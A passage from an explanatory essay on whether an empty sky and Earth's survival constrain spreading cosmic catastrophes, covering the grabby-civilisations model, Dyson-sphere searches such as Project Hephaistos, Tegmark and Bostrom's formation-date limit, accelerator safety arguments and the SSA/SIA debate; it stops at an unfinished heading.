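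They built the model to explain why we appeared so early. If the chance of producing advanced life rises as steeply with time as the hard steps imply, most of it should appear on planets that stay habitable for far longer than the Earth. Small stars can shine for trillions of years. By their calculation, more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would explain our early arrival by imposing a deadline. Once they have taken all the space, nobody new can appear, so anyone in an empty region must have arrived before then.

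Hanson and colleagues estimate that other civilisations now hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, though nobody has observed any of this space. The estimate follows from assuming that the universe is filling up and that our date is typical. If our date is typical, a new civilisation usually appears when others already hold between a third and a half of the universe.

Most of these volumes in view would look larger than the full moon, so we could notice them without a telescope if they looked clearly different from untouched space. Hanson and colleagues infer that we see none because grabby civilisations expand so fast. In one of their simulations, with n = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, at least three-quarters of new grabby civilisations could already see another when they began. With n = 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, at least a quarter could see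 none and would have to wait more than 400 million years to see one. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that the true speed is more than half the speed of light.

If they are right, we can infer very little from an empty sky about whether destruction can travel between stars, because we would expect to see no sign of it even if half the universe had already been destroyed.

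The model also quantifies the conflict between common neighbours and a high q. Suppose civilisations like ours last a million years on average and a few of them become grabby. To expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in the Milky Way, we would have to put the chance of becoming grabby below about one in 10,000. To expect one that is active in the Milky Way now, we would have to put it below one in ten million. So anyone who accepts the model and thinks our galaxy has been full of civilisations must also think that almost none of them become grabby.

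#### Objections to the model

Kipping mainly objects that the model depends on hard steps, whose existence Mills and colleagues dispute. The dispute matters because we look early only if the chance of advanced life rises steeply with time. Olson's model, which has no hard steps, assumes that a planet can produce an advanced civilisation only when it is between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. If nobody expands, civilisations appear on average 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, with a standard deviation of 5.3 billion years, so we would be early by too little to need an explanation.

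That assumption rules out planets that take much longer, including many around small stars. Hanson and colleagues argue that such strict limits make sense only if advanced life must develop much as it did on Earth. Ocean worlds, for instance, may avoid many of the problems that could make a planet around a small star uninhabitable, though nobody knows whether an ocean world can produce a technological civilisation.

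A universe that is about half full is also unusual. In Kipping's simpler model, starting from half full, a tenfold increase in the rate of outbreaks makes the universe 99.9 per cent full, and a tenfold decrease makes it 93 per cent empty. Our uncertainty about the rate spans far more than a factor of 100. Hanson and colleagues can place us near the middle only because they treat our date as typical. Someone who rejects that step can explain the empty sky by supposing that outbreaks are extremely rare, and then has no reason to think they spread fast. This seems the most serious weakness, since the rarity of life could explain the empty sky with fewer assumptions.

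Inferring high speed also requires us to recognise a grabby volume when we see one, and we might not if machines can spread as quietly as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes. Hanson and colleagues accept that the signs might be subtle. In that case expansion could be slower, and astronomers might find long circular arcs across the sky where altered space meets untouched space. One reader of Centauri Dreams asked whether life on Earth might itself be the result of such an "infection". We can't be sure we know what untouched space looks like if we have never seen the alternative.

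### What astronomers have looked for

Most searches for large-scale alien technology look for waste heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation might surround its star with structures that capture the starlight, now called a *Dyson sphere*. The structures would have to release the energy after using it, and at a few hundred degrees above absolute zero they would release it as infrared light. A star surrounded in this way, or a galaxy of such stars, would therefore be faint in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

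#### Searches of whole galaxies

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) carried out the largest search of nearby galaxies, reported in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*. They used data from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky in the infrared, and covered about 100,000 galaxies, a thousand times more than the only earlier search of this kind. They began with 202,851 sources that looked too extended to be single stars. After removing contaminated images, crowded regions and obvious stars, they inspected the remaining 75,846 by eye and eventually produced a catalogue of the 563 reddest.

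None of the galaxies converts more than 85 per cent of its starlight into infrared. Fifty are bright enough in the infrared to be converting more than half. Dust heated by young stars also glows in the infrared, so these figures are upper limits on alien activity, not evidence of it. Astronomers had done little work on ninety of the reddest sources. Griffith and colleagues thought most of these were probably galaxies forming stars rapidly, but recommended studying them further.

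If we treat the galaxies as independent trials, the rule of three implies that fewer than about three in 100,000 nearby galaxies are in the most extreme state. That is good evidence against probes that routinely consume entire galaxies and leave them glowing. But the galaxies are not really independent, because a front that crossed between them would affect many at once. If outbreaks began in only one galaxy per million, as in Kipping's example, all 100,000 surveyed galaxies could easily lie in a region that no front had yet reached. The survey also would not detect machines that killed every living thing in a galaxy but left its stars alone.

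#### Project Hephaistos

Other astronomers have looked for Dyson spheres around individual stars. Griffith and colleagues report that an earlier search by Jugaku and Nishimura found no nearly complete sphere around any of 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light years. Richard Carrigan examined 11,000 infrared sources from an older satellite and found a few weak candidates, the best of which generally looked like dusty stars.

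A Swedish-led project has since searched a much larger sample, about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) combined data from WISE and two other surveys and reported seven candidates, all small red stars. Between 7 and 17 per cent of the light from each appeared to come out in the infrared, as might happen with a partial Dyson sphere. Rings of warm dust could produce a similar excess, but astronomers had not seen such rings around mature stars of this type.

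A more ordinary explanation is that distant galaxies lie almost directly behind the stars. WISE blurs its longer-wavelength images over 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so such a galaxy can look like part of the star. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates. These small stars seldom give off detectable radio waves, but galaxies with active black holes often do. Sharper radio images later showed that one of the sources was such a galaxy, about five arcseconds from the star. The astronomer Andrew Blain estimated that dusty galaxies of the right type are common enough for chance alignments to account for all seven candidates.

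By 2026 the project had three more candidates. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) compared the positions of the infrared light and the star for the nine candidates that were still unexplained. They found strong evidence of a background galaxy in two cases, suggestive evidence in one and marginal evidence in four. The other two, called D and I, showed no obvious contamination.

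Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope then settled the cases of D and E, the latter being one of the marginal candidates. In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found a dusty galaxy within about one arcsecond of each star and concluded that these galaxies, rather than anything near the stars, caused the infrared excess. Older images had given no clear sign of the galaxy near D, so candidate I, the only one that still looks clean, may need equally sharp images before anyone can say what it is.

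Even a confirmed Dyson sphere would not have been a sign of disaster, since a peaceful civilisation might build one. The lack of a confirmed one also shows little about spreading catastrophes. A front moving at a tenth of the speed of light from the edge of the region the project searched would reach us only about 9,000 years after we could first see it, so we would be very unlikely to be looking during that time. The searches are a better test for civilisations that convert their own star and go no further.

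#### Looking for the remains of local catastrophes

Local catastrophes are much harder to see. In 2016 Adam Stevens and colleagues proposed looking for civilisations that had destroyed themselves. One sign would be the changes that a war or a runaway technology would make to a planet's atmosphere. Such a search would tell us something about L that we can't learn from the absence of spreading catastrophes. If astronomers examined the atmospheres of thousands of planets and found many such ruins, we should worry more about our own future. So far they have not made a survey that could find them.

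In *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (2025), Kipping suggests that the first alien civilisation anyone detects might be a dying one, because the first examples astronomers find of something are often extreme. The first confirmed planets outside the Solar System orbit a pulsar, the remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 such planets known in December 2025 were found around pulsars. Similarly, fewer than one star in a hundred is a giant, but giants make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye because they are so bright.

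In Kipping's argument, the distance at which we can detect a source is proportional to the square root of its brightness, so the volume in which we can detect it is proportional to the brightness to the power 3/2. If civilisations spent only a millionth of their existence in a "loud" phase, we would still be more likely to detect a loud one first if it were more than 10,000 times as bright as a quiet one, because 10,000 to the power 3/2 is a million. For a civilisation that lasted 10,000 years, the loud phase would last about four days and release one per cent of all the energy the civilisation ever used.

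It is unclear whether any real disaster would be bright enough for us to detect. Kipping says that a global nuclear war would be the brightest thing humanity could produce, but the Sun gives off more energy in a millionth of a second than all the world's nuclear weapons contain. The hypothesis is more plausible for disasters that use the energy of a star, but the toy model doesn't show that civilisations ever become able to use that much. If the hypothesis is right, we will learn little about how civilisations usually end from the first ruin we find, because we will have found it for being unusual.

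Kipping recommends watching the whole sky repeatedly for brief events that no known natural process explains, rather than looking for one particular technology. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is beginning to make this possible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* also recommends searching closer to Earth, for instance by examining images of the Moon for alien artefacts, as Davies and Wagner proposed. A dormant probe on the Moon would prove that machines can cross interstellar space, even if every star looked normal.

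## Why our own survival is weak evidence

Telescopes are little use for detecting a front that travels almost as fast as light, so our only observation about such fronts is that none has reached us. Any observer would find the same, however common the fronts are, because nobody survives in the regions they have overrun. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

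In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg illustrates this kind of bias with the work of the statistician Abraham Wald. During the Second World War, Wald studied the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat to advise where to add armour. He recommended armouring the places where these aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit there had not returned. Similarly, we can examine only a planet that has survived.

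Every planet on which somebody is asking this question has escaped its neighbours' catastrophes, whether q is one in a billion or one in two. The earlier limits on q did not account for this. They treated the Earth as if it had been picked in advance, in which case its chance of escaping would be (1 − q)^N. An intact Earth proves that no front has arrived here, but not that fronts seldom arrive at planets like ours.

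Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that our survival alone cannot rule out that something sterilises a typical neighbourhood of space every thousand years (10,000 in a later, expanded version of the paper). If catastrophes came every thousand years on average, the chance that a given planet would last 4.6 billion years, as the Earth has, would be about one in a number with two million digits. But if observers always take that long to evolve, all of them would live on planets that had been this lucky. They would see a long and peaceful past, as we do, but could expect to survive only about another thousand years.

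Under this hypothesis, the universe would have to be enormous to contain any observers. Even if each of 100 billion galaxies had a billion Earth-like planets, or 10²⁰ in total, almost certainly none would survive. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts against the hypothesis, because they follow different rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

The selection effect explains why we find a peaceful past, but it does not protect us in the future. *Cosmological Aspects of Higgs Vacuum Metastability* (2018) points out that surviving for a further period, such as a year, therefore sets a limit on vacuum decay that the effect does not bias. One year is a weak test, because at the 5 per cent threshold it rules out only catastrophes that happen, on average, more than about once every four months.

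We could also apply the test to people in the past. Suppose somebody 5,000 years ago had proposed that a catastrophe comes every thousand years on average. The chance of humanity lasting until today would have been less than one per cent, so we could now reject the proposal. We could not reject an average of 10,000 years, which would have given humanity a 61 per cent chance of lasting this long. There were already people at the start of those 5,000 years who could have died, which was not true when the Earth formed. This is a reply to the objection that anyone looking back over the period must have survived it.

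### What the Earth's formation date adds

Survivors cannot tell from their survival alone how dangerous the universe is, but Tegmark and Bostrom found a way to learn about much longer intervals by considering when observers appear. If catastrophes are frequent, few places stay intact for long, so most observers should appear early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that catastrophes are not frequent.

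To turn this into a calculation, they started with an estimate, f(t), of how many habitable planets formed at each time *t* after the Big Bang. The estimate came from simulations that included the gradual build-up of heavy elements and the damage done by supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. They then assumed that catastrophes strike at random, with an average interval of τ. The chance of escaping catastrophe for a time t is e^(−t/τ), which is 37 per cent when t equals τ and 5 per cent when t equals 3τ.

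Suppose that a planet forms at time t and takes a further time *s* to produce observers. It has to escape for a total time of t + s, and the chance of this is

e^(−(t+s)/τ) = e^(−t/τ) × e^(−s/τ)

Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve. But if that time has the same distribution on early and late planets, the second factor reduces the number of observers on all of them by the same proportion and does not affect the comparison. The formation dates that observers find for their own planets should therefore be distributed as f(t) × e^(−t/τ), scaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

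The shorter the interval, the more this favours early planets. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. The second column of the table compares the Earth's chance of escaping with that of a planet formed four billion years earlier.

| Average interval between catastrophes, τ | The Earth's chance of escaping, relative to the earlier planet's | Tegmark and Bostrom's confidence that τ is not shorter than this |
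|---|---|---|
| 10 billion years | 67% | No useful limit |
| 2.5 billion years | 20% | 95% |
| 1.6 billion years | 8% | 99% |
| 1.1 billion years | 2.6% | 99.9% |

For each value of τ, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated the probability that an observer's planet would have formed at least as late as the Earth. This probability is below 5 per cent if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, and below one in a thousand if τ is less than 1.1 billion years. They therefore concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such catastrophes happen no more than about once per billion years. They thought uncertainty about planet formation could change the result by about 20 per cent.

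This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. In *Are you confident about that?*, written for *Nature*'s news service, Ball (2005) presented the limit as an estimate, writing that one habitable planet is sterilised every 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent probability. Ball also asked whether Tegmark and Bostrom had produced knowledge out of ignorance, as critics had accused the astrophysicist Richard Gott of doing when he predicted humanity's lifespan from its place in history. Tegmark and Bostrom did use a measurement, the Earth's age, and a physical model of planet formation, but they also had to assume that we are typical of all observers, which some philosophers reject.

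If we accept that assumption, the formation date restores much of the evidence that the selection effect removed. The limit at 95 per cent confidence is one catastrophe every 2.5 billion years, which means we would expect at most five or six to have reached our part of space since the Big Bang. If survival were an ordinary trial, with no selection effect, the limit would be three. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the limit is about 12 with the selection effect and seven without it. Correcting for the selection effect in this way therefore weakens the limit by less than a factor of two.

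### Neighbours and our own experiments

Tegmark and Bostrom apply their limit to *exogenous* catastrophes, those whose frequency does not depend on human activity or our level of technology. These include disasters caused by other civilisations. One of their examples is annihilation by a hostile race of space-colonising robots. A vacuum bubble that someone triggered in another galaxy would also count.

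But the calculation assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for neighbours. Cosmic rays have been colliding for most of the history of the universe, whereas nobody could lose control of a machine before civilisations existed. Suppose that spreading catastrophes became possible only a billion years ago and have since reached a typical place once every 1.1 billion years. A given place would then have had a 40 per cent chance of escaping until now, so we could not use our late date to reject this rate with anything like 99.9 per cent confidence. The models by Olson and by Hanson and colleagues handle this better, because they let the rate of new civilisations change over time.

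Even a reliable limit on the rate of arriving fronts would constrain only the product of N and q, not q itself.

The limit does not apply to disasters that become possible only when a civilisation develops a particular technology. Tegmark and Bostrom mention nuclear war, engineered microbes and nanotechnology, and conclude that "we still have plenty to worry about". The Earth's formation date would be the same whether or not civilisations usually destroy themselves a century after inventing such things, so it gives us no limit on L.

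They make an exception for particle accelerators, because similar collisions happen in nature. They use an estimate from the safety review for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider that natural collisions would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. If such disasters occur naturally at most once per billion years, the probability that accelerators would cause one is at most 10⁻¹² per year.

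Tegmark and Bostrom call this risk reassuringly small, but it is too high by the standard the physicist Adrian Kent uses in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He finds that, to be consistent with the limits governments already set for radiation, the probability of such a catastrophe would have to be about 10⁻¹⁵ per year or less, even if we placed no value on future generations. With eight billion people alive, a yearly risk of 10⁻¹² amounts to one expected death every 125 years. That average makes the risk sound more tolerable than it is, because the deaths would all come at once and leave nobody to recover.

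Our survival since the Large Hadron Collider began running in 2008 doesn't settle the question, because nobody would be left to consider the evidence if it had destroyed the Earth. But Sandberg describes a less obvious test, based on a scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In it, the builders of an accelerator can never get it to start, because each attempt is stopped by an ordinary fault such as a power cut or a blown fuse. They eventually realise that the machine would kill everyone if it started, so the only people alive to ask about the failures are those whose machines failed.

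Suppose a machine has a 99 per cent chance of destroying its planet if it runs, and a 10 per cent chance of being stopped by an ordinary fault before it runs. Out of 1,000 such planets, faults would save 100, and only nine of the other 900 would survive, so about 92 per cent of the survivors would remember a fault. The Large Hadron Collider did have some well-known breakdowns, but it went on to run for years and find the Higgs boson. This is some evidence that it was not extremely dangerous. It can't rule out a risk of one in a million, because such a risk would hardly change how often survivors remember faults.

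Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors raise the opposite worry, that a catastrophe may be long overdue and unexpectedly easy to set off. They compare our situation to an overinflated balloon, whose survival so far doesn't show what would happen if somebody touched it with a pin. The comparison applies only to disasters for which pressure has been building, and they give no direct evidence that this is happening on Earth. But their argument is a good reason not to treat a long natural history as a safety test for something that nature has never done.

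### Kent's objection

The first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper said that if planet-destroying catastrophes were very frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, called this a fundamental error, arguing that it did not follow from their assumptions.

For example, suppose one planet formed five billion years after the Big Bang and another formed nine billion years after it. Both need 4.6 billion years to produce observers, and catastrophes strike each planet separately, once per billion years on average. Each planet then has a chance of e^(−4.6), or about one per cent, of lasting long enough. The younger planet's late start is not a disadvantage, because nothing could have destroyed it during the extra four billion years before it formed. Observers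 would be rare, but their planets would have the same mixture of formation dates as planets in general.

The factor e^(−t/τ) is correct only if a catastrophe that happens before a planet forms can stop it from forming or from ever producing observers. In the first version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom described catastrophes that strike planets at random, an assumption that does not justify the factor. In the expanded version, dated 18 December 2005, they described catastrophes that sterilise or destroy regions of space. They used the formation date mainly to limit the risk of vacuum decay, and the survival of other planets and stars to limit the risk of disasters involving black holes or strange matter. The numerical limits stayed the same.

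Kent withdrew the objection on the same day, two days after submitting it. The withdrawal notice, under the new title *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, gives no reason except that "a revised version will appear in due course". In their expanded paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and two others for "spotting loopholes" in the first version. Kent probably withdrew the comment because they had corrected the argument and it no longer applied, but this is a guess from the dates and the acknowledgement. Nothing in the notice suggests that Kent had decided the objection was wrong, and it is clearly right for catastrophes that strike planets one at a time.

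A late formation date may or may not be informative, depending on whether observers like us can still arise in a place after the catastrophe has reached it.

| What happens | Can observers like us arise there later? | Is the Earth's late date evidence that it is rare? |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay converts a region | No | Yes |
| Machines consume every planet and stay | No | Yes, though the rate will have changed over time |
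| Machines stay but attack only after hearing radio signals | Yes, briefly | No |
| A disaster sterilises one planet and leaves the rest of the region alone | Yes, on other planets | No |
| A front kills everything it passes but leaves gas that can form new planets | Yes, on the new planets | No, if new planets keep forming |

Stross imagined the machines in the third row. They would prevent advanced civilisations in a region but not young ones, which would keep appearing and remain undisturbed until their first broadcasts reached the nearest machine. A civilisation about a century after the invention of radio could therefore exist on a planet of any age.

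For vacuum decay, the argument is stronger than Tegmark and Bostrom's main calculation suggests. The cosmologist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to them that a place stays intact only if no bubble has started anywhere in its past light cone. The volume of space and time in that cone grows as t⁴, as in the earlier formula for arriving fronts, so the chance of escaping is e^(−(t/τ)⁴), which falls much more steeply than in the main calculation.

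For example, if τ is 10 billion years, a place is 1.6 times as likely to be intact nine billion years after the Big Bang as today under the simple exponential, and about 18 times as likely under the fourth power. With the fourth power, frequent vacuum decay would make it even more surprising to find ourselves here so late. Tegmark and Bostrom kept the simple exponential as the more cautious choice.

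### Evidence that needs no neighbours

We can test the danger of some accidents against natural events, even though we can't be sure that alien neighbours have run the same experiments. Cosmic rays are protons and atomic nuclei that cross space at almost the speed of light, and the most energetic carry far more energy than any accelerator can give a particle. If a collision in an accelerator could start a catastrophe, a similar collision between cosmic rays should already have started one somewhere.

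Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument in 1983 to ask whether an accelerator could trigger vacuum decay. In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut recalls their finding that many pairs of cosmic rays have collided in our past light cone with energies of up to 10²⁰ electronvolts, about seven million times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider. Hut then extended the argument to heavy nuclei, and *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* updates his figures. About 10⁴⁷ suitable collisions between iron nuclei have occurred in our past light cone, while the collider at Brookhaven was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei in its lifetime. After allowing for gold being much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, the reviewers put the probability that the collider would cause vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

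They reasoned that "our existence is evidence" that no such transition has happened in our past light cone. That part is certain, since we would not be here otherwise. But to get a limit on the danger of each collision, they also had to assume that we would probably not be here if collisions were dangerous. The selection effect undermines this assumption, because anyone counting the 10⁴⁷ collisions afterwards would find that none had destroyed the universe, however many were likely to.

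Tegmark and Bostrom's argument restores most of the limit's strength. If the date of Earth's formation shows that we should expect no more than about 12 bubbles to have reached us since the Big Bang, we can divide 12 by the number of collisions. By this rough calculation, the limit for gold rises from 2 × 10⁻²⁶ to about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁵, which is still far below the risk that Kent would tolerate. The limit of 10⁻¹² per year is much weaker because it assumes only that these collisions happen 1,000 times as often in nature as in accelerators, and for vacuum decay the ratio is far higher.

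#### Intact planets and stars

We have better evidence about disasters that stay where they start, because we could survive to see them happen elsewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom note that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. The seven planets other than Earth give us about 32 billion planet-years without such a conversion. By the rule of three, the average time before a single planet converts is then probably more than about 11 billion years.

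Sandberg doubts that these planets escape the selection effect. A collapsing planet would probably release enough energy to sterilise the whole solar system, so we could not have found ourselves next to one. Distant bodies are safer evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom point to planets that astronomers have seen pass in front of other stars, and to the many stars more than ten billion years old. The old stars are especially useful because dangerous particles would be more likely to get stuck in a star than in a planet. Neither kind of evidence helps us assess machines that choose their targets, since a machine designed to attack living planets would not target Jupiter.

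The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its surface directly. The Brookhaven reviewers calculated that fast iron nuclei had hit iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times without turning the Moon into strange matter. Cosmic rays also collide in the gas between the stars. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, forming stars would sweep them up and turn into strange matter, which would look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in each galaxy, which puts a strict limit on how often this happens. Sandberg explains that observers in a dangerous universe should see many supernovae in distant galaxies, even if they could live only where few had occurred nearby.

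Both limits depend on how strangelets behave. The Moon's survival is weak evidence if strangelets form only in collisions between gold nuclei, and only at rest relative to the colliding pair, because those made by cosmic rays would then hit the Moon too fast to survive. The supernova limit fails if strangelets decay before a star can collect them but last long enough to do harm in a laboratory. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* mentions another possibility, that strange matter stops growing before it reaches the mass of the Earth. Every star might then have a small strange core that we couldn't detect, so a star that looks intact could still be damaged. These assumptions are contrived, and the Brookhaven reviewers stressed that making them does not make a disaster more likely.

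#### Black holes and white dwarfs

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared that it might make microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* estimates that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth had already equalled about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes, "and the planet still exists". The figure is a billion for the Sun and 10³¹ for the visible universe.

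Besides the selection effect, the speed of the black holes is a reason not to rely on the Earth's survival as evidence. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary particle, whatever they produce continues at nearly the speed of light, so an electrically neutral black hole made this way could pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a black hole might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. The Earth could therefore have survived billions of years of cosmic rays and still be vulnerable to the collider.

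Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, looked for bodies dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. They did not expect such black holes to be dangerous, because standard theory predicts that they would evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, and the collider could make them only if space had extra dimensions of a suitable kind. But they assumed for the sake of argument that the black holes existed, were neutral and never evaporated. They then calculated how fast such a black hole would grow, using the fastest plausible growth rate for the Earth and the slowest for dense stars.

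White dwarfs are good detectors of dangerous black holes. They are the remains of dead stars, with about the mass of the Sun in a body the size of the Earth. A white dwarf at least as heavy as the Sun would stop any black hole the collider could produce, and the black hole would then consume it. With one extra dimension, this would take at most a few thousand years. With three, it would take at most 80 million years, compared with billions of years for the Earth. With four or more, consuming the Earth would take around 100 billion years, much longer than the Sun will last.

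The test works only for white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields, because strong fields deflect cosmic rays or make them lose energy before they reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano list eight suitable white dwarfs, aged from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. Neutron stars are even denser but have stronger fields. However, some have a companion star, where cosmic rays could make neutral black holes that would travel into the neutron star without being deflected. The black holes would destroy the neutron star within about ten million years, yet astronomers know of such pairs that are a billion years old.

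If black holes had destroyed those eight white dwarfs, astronomers on Earth would still be here to notice that the stars were missing, so the stars' survival is real evidence in a way that the Earth's is not. The argument also doesn't depend on the details of what happens inside a black hole, because the behavior of matter some distance away mostly determines how the black hole grows.

#### Where the evidence runs out

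Seeing intact stars is not evidence against vacuum decay. Light from a star's destruction would reach us at practically the same moment as the bubble, so the stars would look intact until the bubble arrived. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* infers safety from the continued existence of the Earth, the stars and the universe. That inference is sound for a black hole in a distant white dwarf, but Tegmark and Bostrom showed that it is unreliable for a vacuum bubble, so the argument there has to rest on the Earth's formation date instead.

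The mistake is still common. *Destroying the universe*, an essay about whether an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay, begins its discussion of cosmic rays by inferring from the universe's survival so far that ordinary astrophysical processes are extremely unlikely to end it. The conclusion is probably right, but supporting it requires the argument from dates as well as our survival.

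The essay is more careful about deliberate attempts, concluding that collisions engineered to bring many particles together are "totally unconstrained" by cosmic rays. Strumia explains that natural high-energy collisions involve only a few particles, so however many occur, they do not test the thousand-particle arrangement that would be needed to trigger the decay. The number of these collisions may be tens of orders of magnitude higher than the usual estimates, because most probably happen near the compact objects that accelerate cosmic rays, such as strongly magnetised neutron stars, where particles are much more crowded than in open space.

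Cosmic rays can therefore replace evidence from other civilisations only when the process we fear also occurs in nature. They are good evidence about ordinary accelerators but no evidence about Strumia's machines or self-replicating probes, which nature does not build. To learn about those from experience, we would need evidence from other civilisations that had the chance to build them.

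## How rules for reasoning about one's own existence change the result

If self-replicating probes are fast or hard to see, the main possible evidence about them is that no nearby civilization's probes have destroyed us. Whether this counts as evidence depends on how we should reason from our own existence, and philosophers have argued for decades about two rules for doing so.

### Two rules and a coin

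Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, called the *reference class*. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you also weight each hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in your situation it predicts.

Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, retells an example from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and know all this, but you can't see your room number.

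Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the chance of heads is still one half, because someone would wake up either way. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), tails is 100 times as probable as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people who could be you.

Then you learn that you are in room 7. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was only one in 100. Under SSA, you should now be 99 per cent sure of heads. Under SIA, you had earlier given tails a higher probability, and the new evidence exactly cancels this, so your probability of heads returns to one half.

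Both rules have consequences that many people find hard to accept. If we replace the rooms with the order in which people are born, SSA leads to the *doomsday argument*, which concludes that we should expect humanity to end fairly soon because we would be unusually early if vast numbers of people were still to come. SIA blocks that argument but leads to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher". In this thought experiment, physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to do a simple experiment to find out which is true, but the philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as probable.

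### What each rule implies about q

Suppose we know we have had 1,000 neighbours, and that q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.01. Imagine 100,000 places where a civilisation would appear at about our date if nothing destroyed the place first. If q is 0, all 100,000 civilisations appear. If q is 0.01, each place has a chance of 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, of escaping destruction, so about four civilisations appear on average.

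If we use SSA and our reference class contains only civilisations that have survived until our date, every member finds its planet undamaged whatever q is, so the probability that q is 0.01 stays at one half. SIA weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in our situation, which is about four if q is 0.01 and 100,000 otherwise, so the probability falls to about 1 in 23,000. The calculation again includes the factor (1 − q)^N, and our survival is as strong as evidence as it would be if somebody had picked out the Earth in advance.

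SIA changes the result even more when we don't know N. Take the earlier example with four equally probable combinations of q and N, and suppose that civilisations like ours are 1,000 times as common in worlds with 1,000 neighbours as in worlds with none.

| q | N | Ordinary trial | SSA, survivors only | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33.3% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 33.3% | 25% | 99.8% |
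| 0.01 | 0 | 33.3% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.001% | 25% | 0.004% |

Under SIA, the probability that q = 0.01 falls to about 0.1 per cent, compared with a third for an ordinary trial. This is the best support the original inference can get, but most of it comes from the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning, which assumes that neighbours were common because there would then be more observers, although astronomers have not found any neighbours.

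The result under SSA depends on the reference class. Suppose we add to the class 100,000 civilisations that arose long before ours, when no front had yet had time to spread. If q is 0, half of the enlarged class lives as late as we do. If q is 0.01, only about four in 100,000 do, so our late date would be very surprising, and the probability that q is 0.01 drops from one half to about 1 in 12,000. Tegmark and Bostrom used this kind of reasoning to derive their limit from the Earth's formation date. Adding the earlier civilisations changes only whom we count, not the universe itself, and there is no agreed way to decide whom to count.

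### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate risks from the Earth's history will underestimate the worst ones. The shadow is the set of possible histories that we could not observe because we would not exist in them.

In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have no eruption, and humanity survives on 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 9 per cent, will find an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as the event becomes deadlier.

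Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. Vacuum decay is their clearest case, and they criticise Hut and Rees for taking comfort from the survival of the Earth and the Moon. They don't extend the warning to risks that we can estimate from other evidence. For example, we know roughly how often a star or black hole should pass close to the Sun from surveys of the surrounding stars, not from the Earth's history.

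#### Thomas's reply

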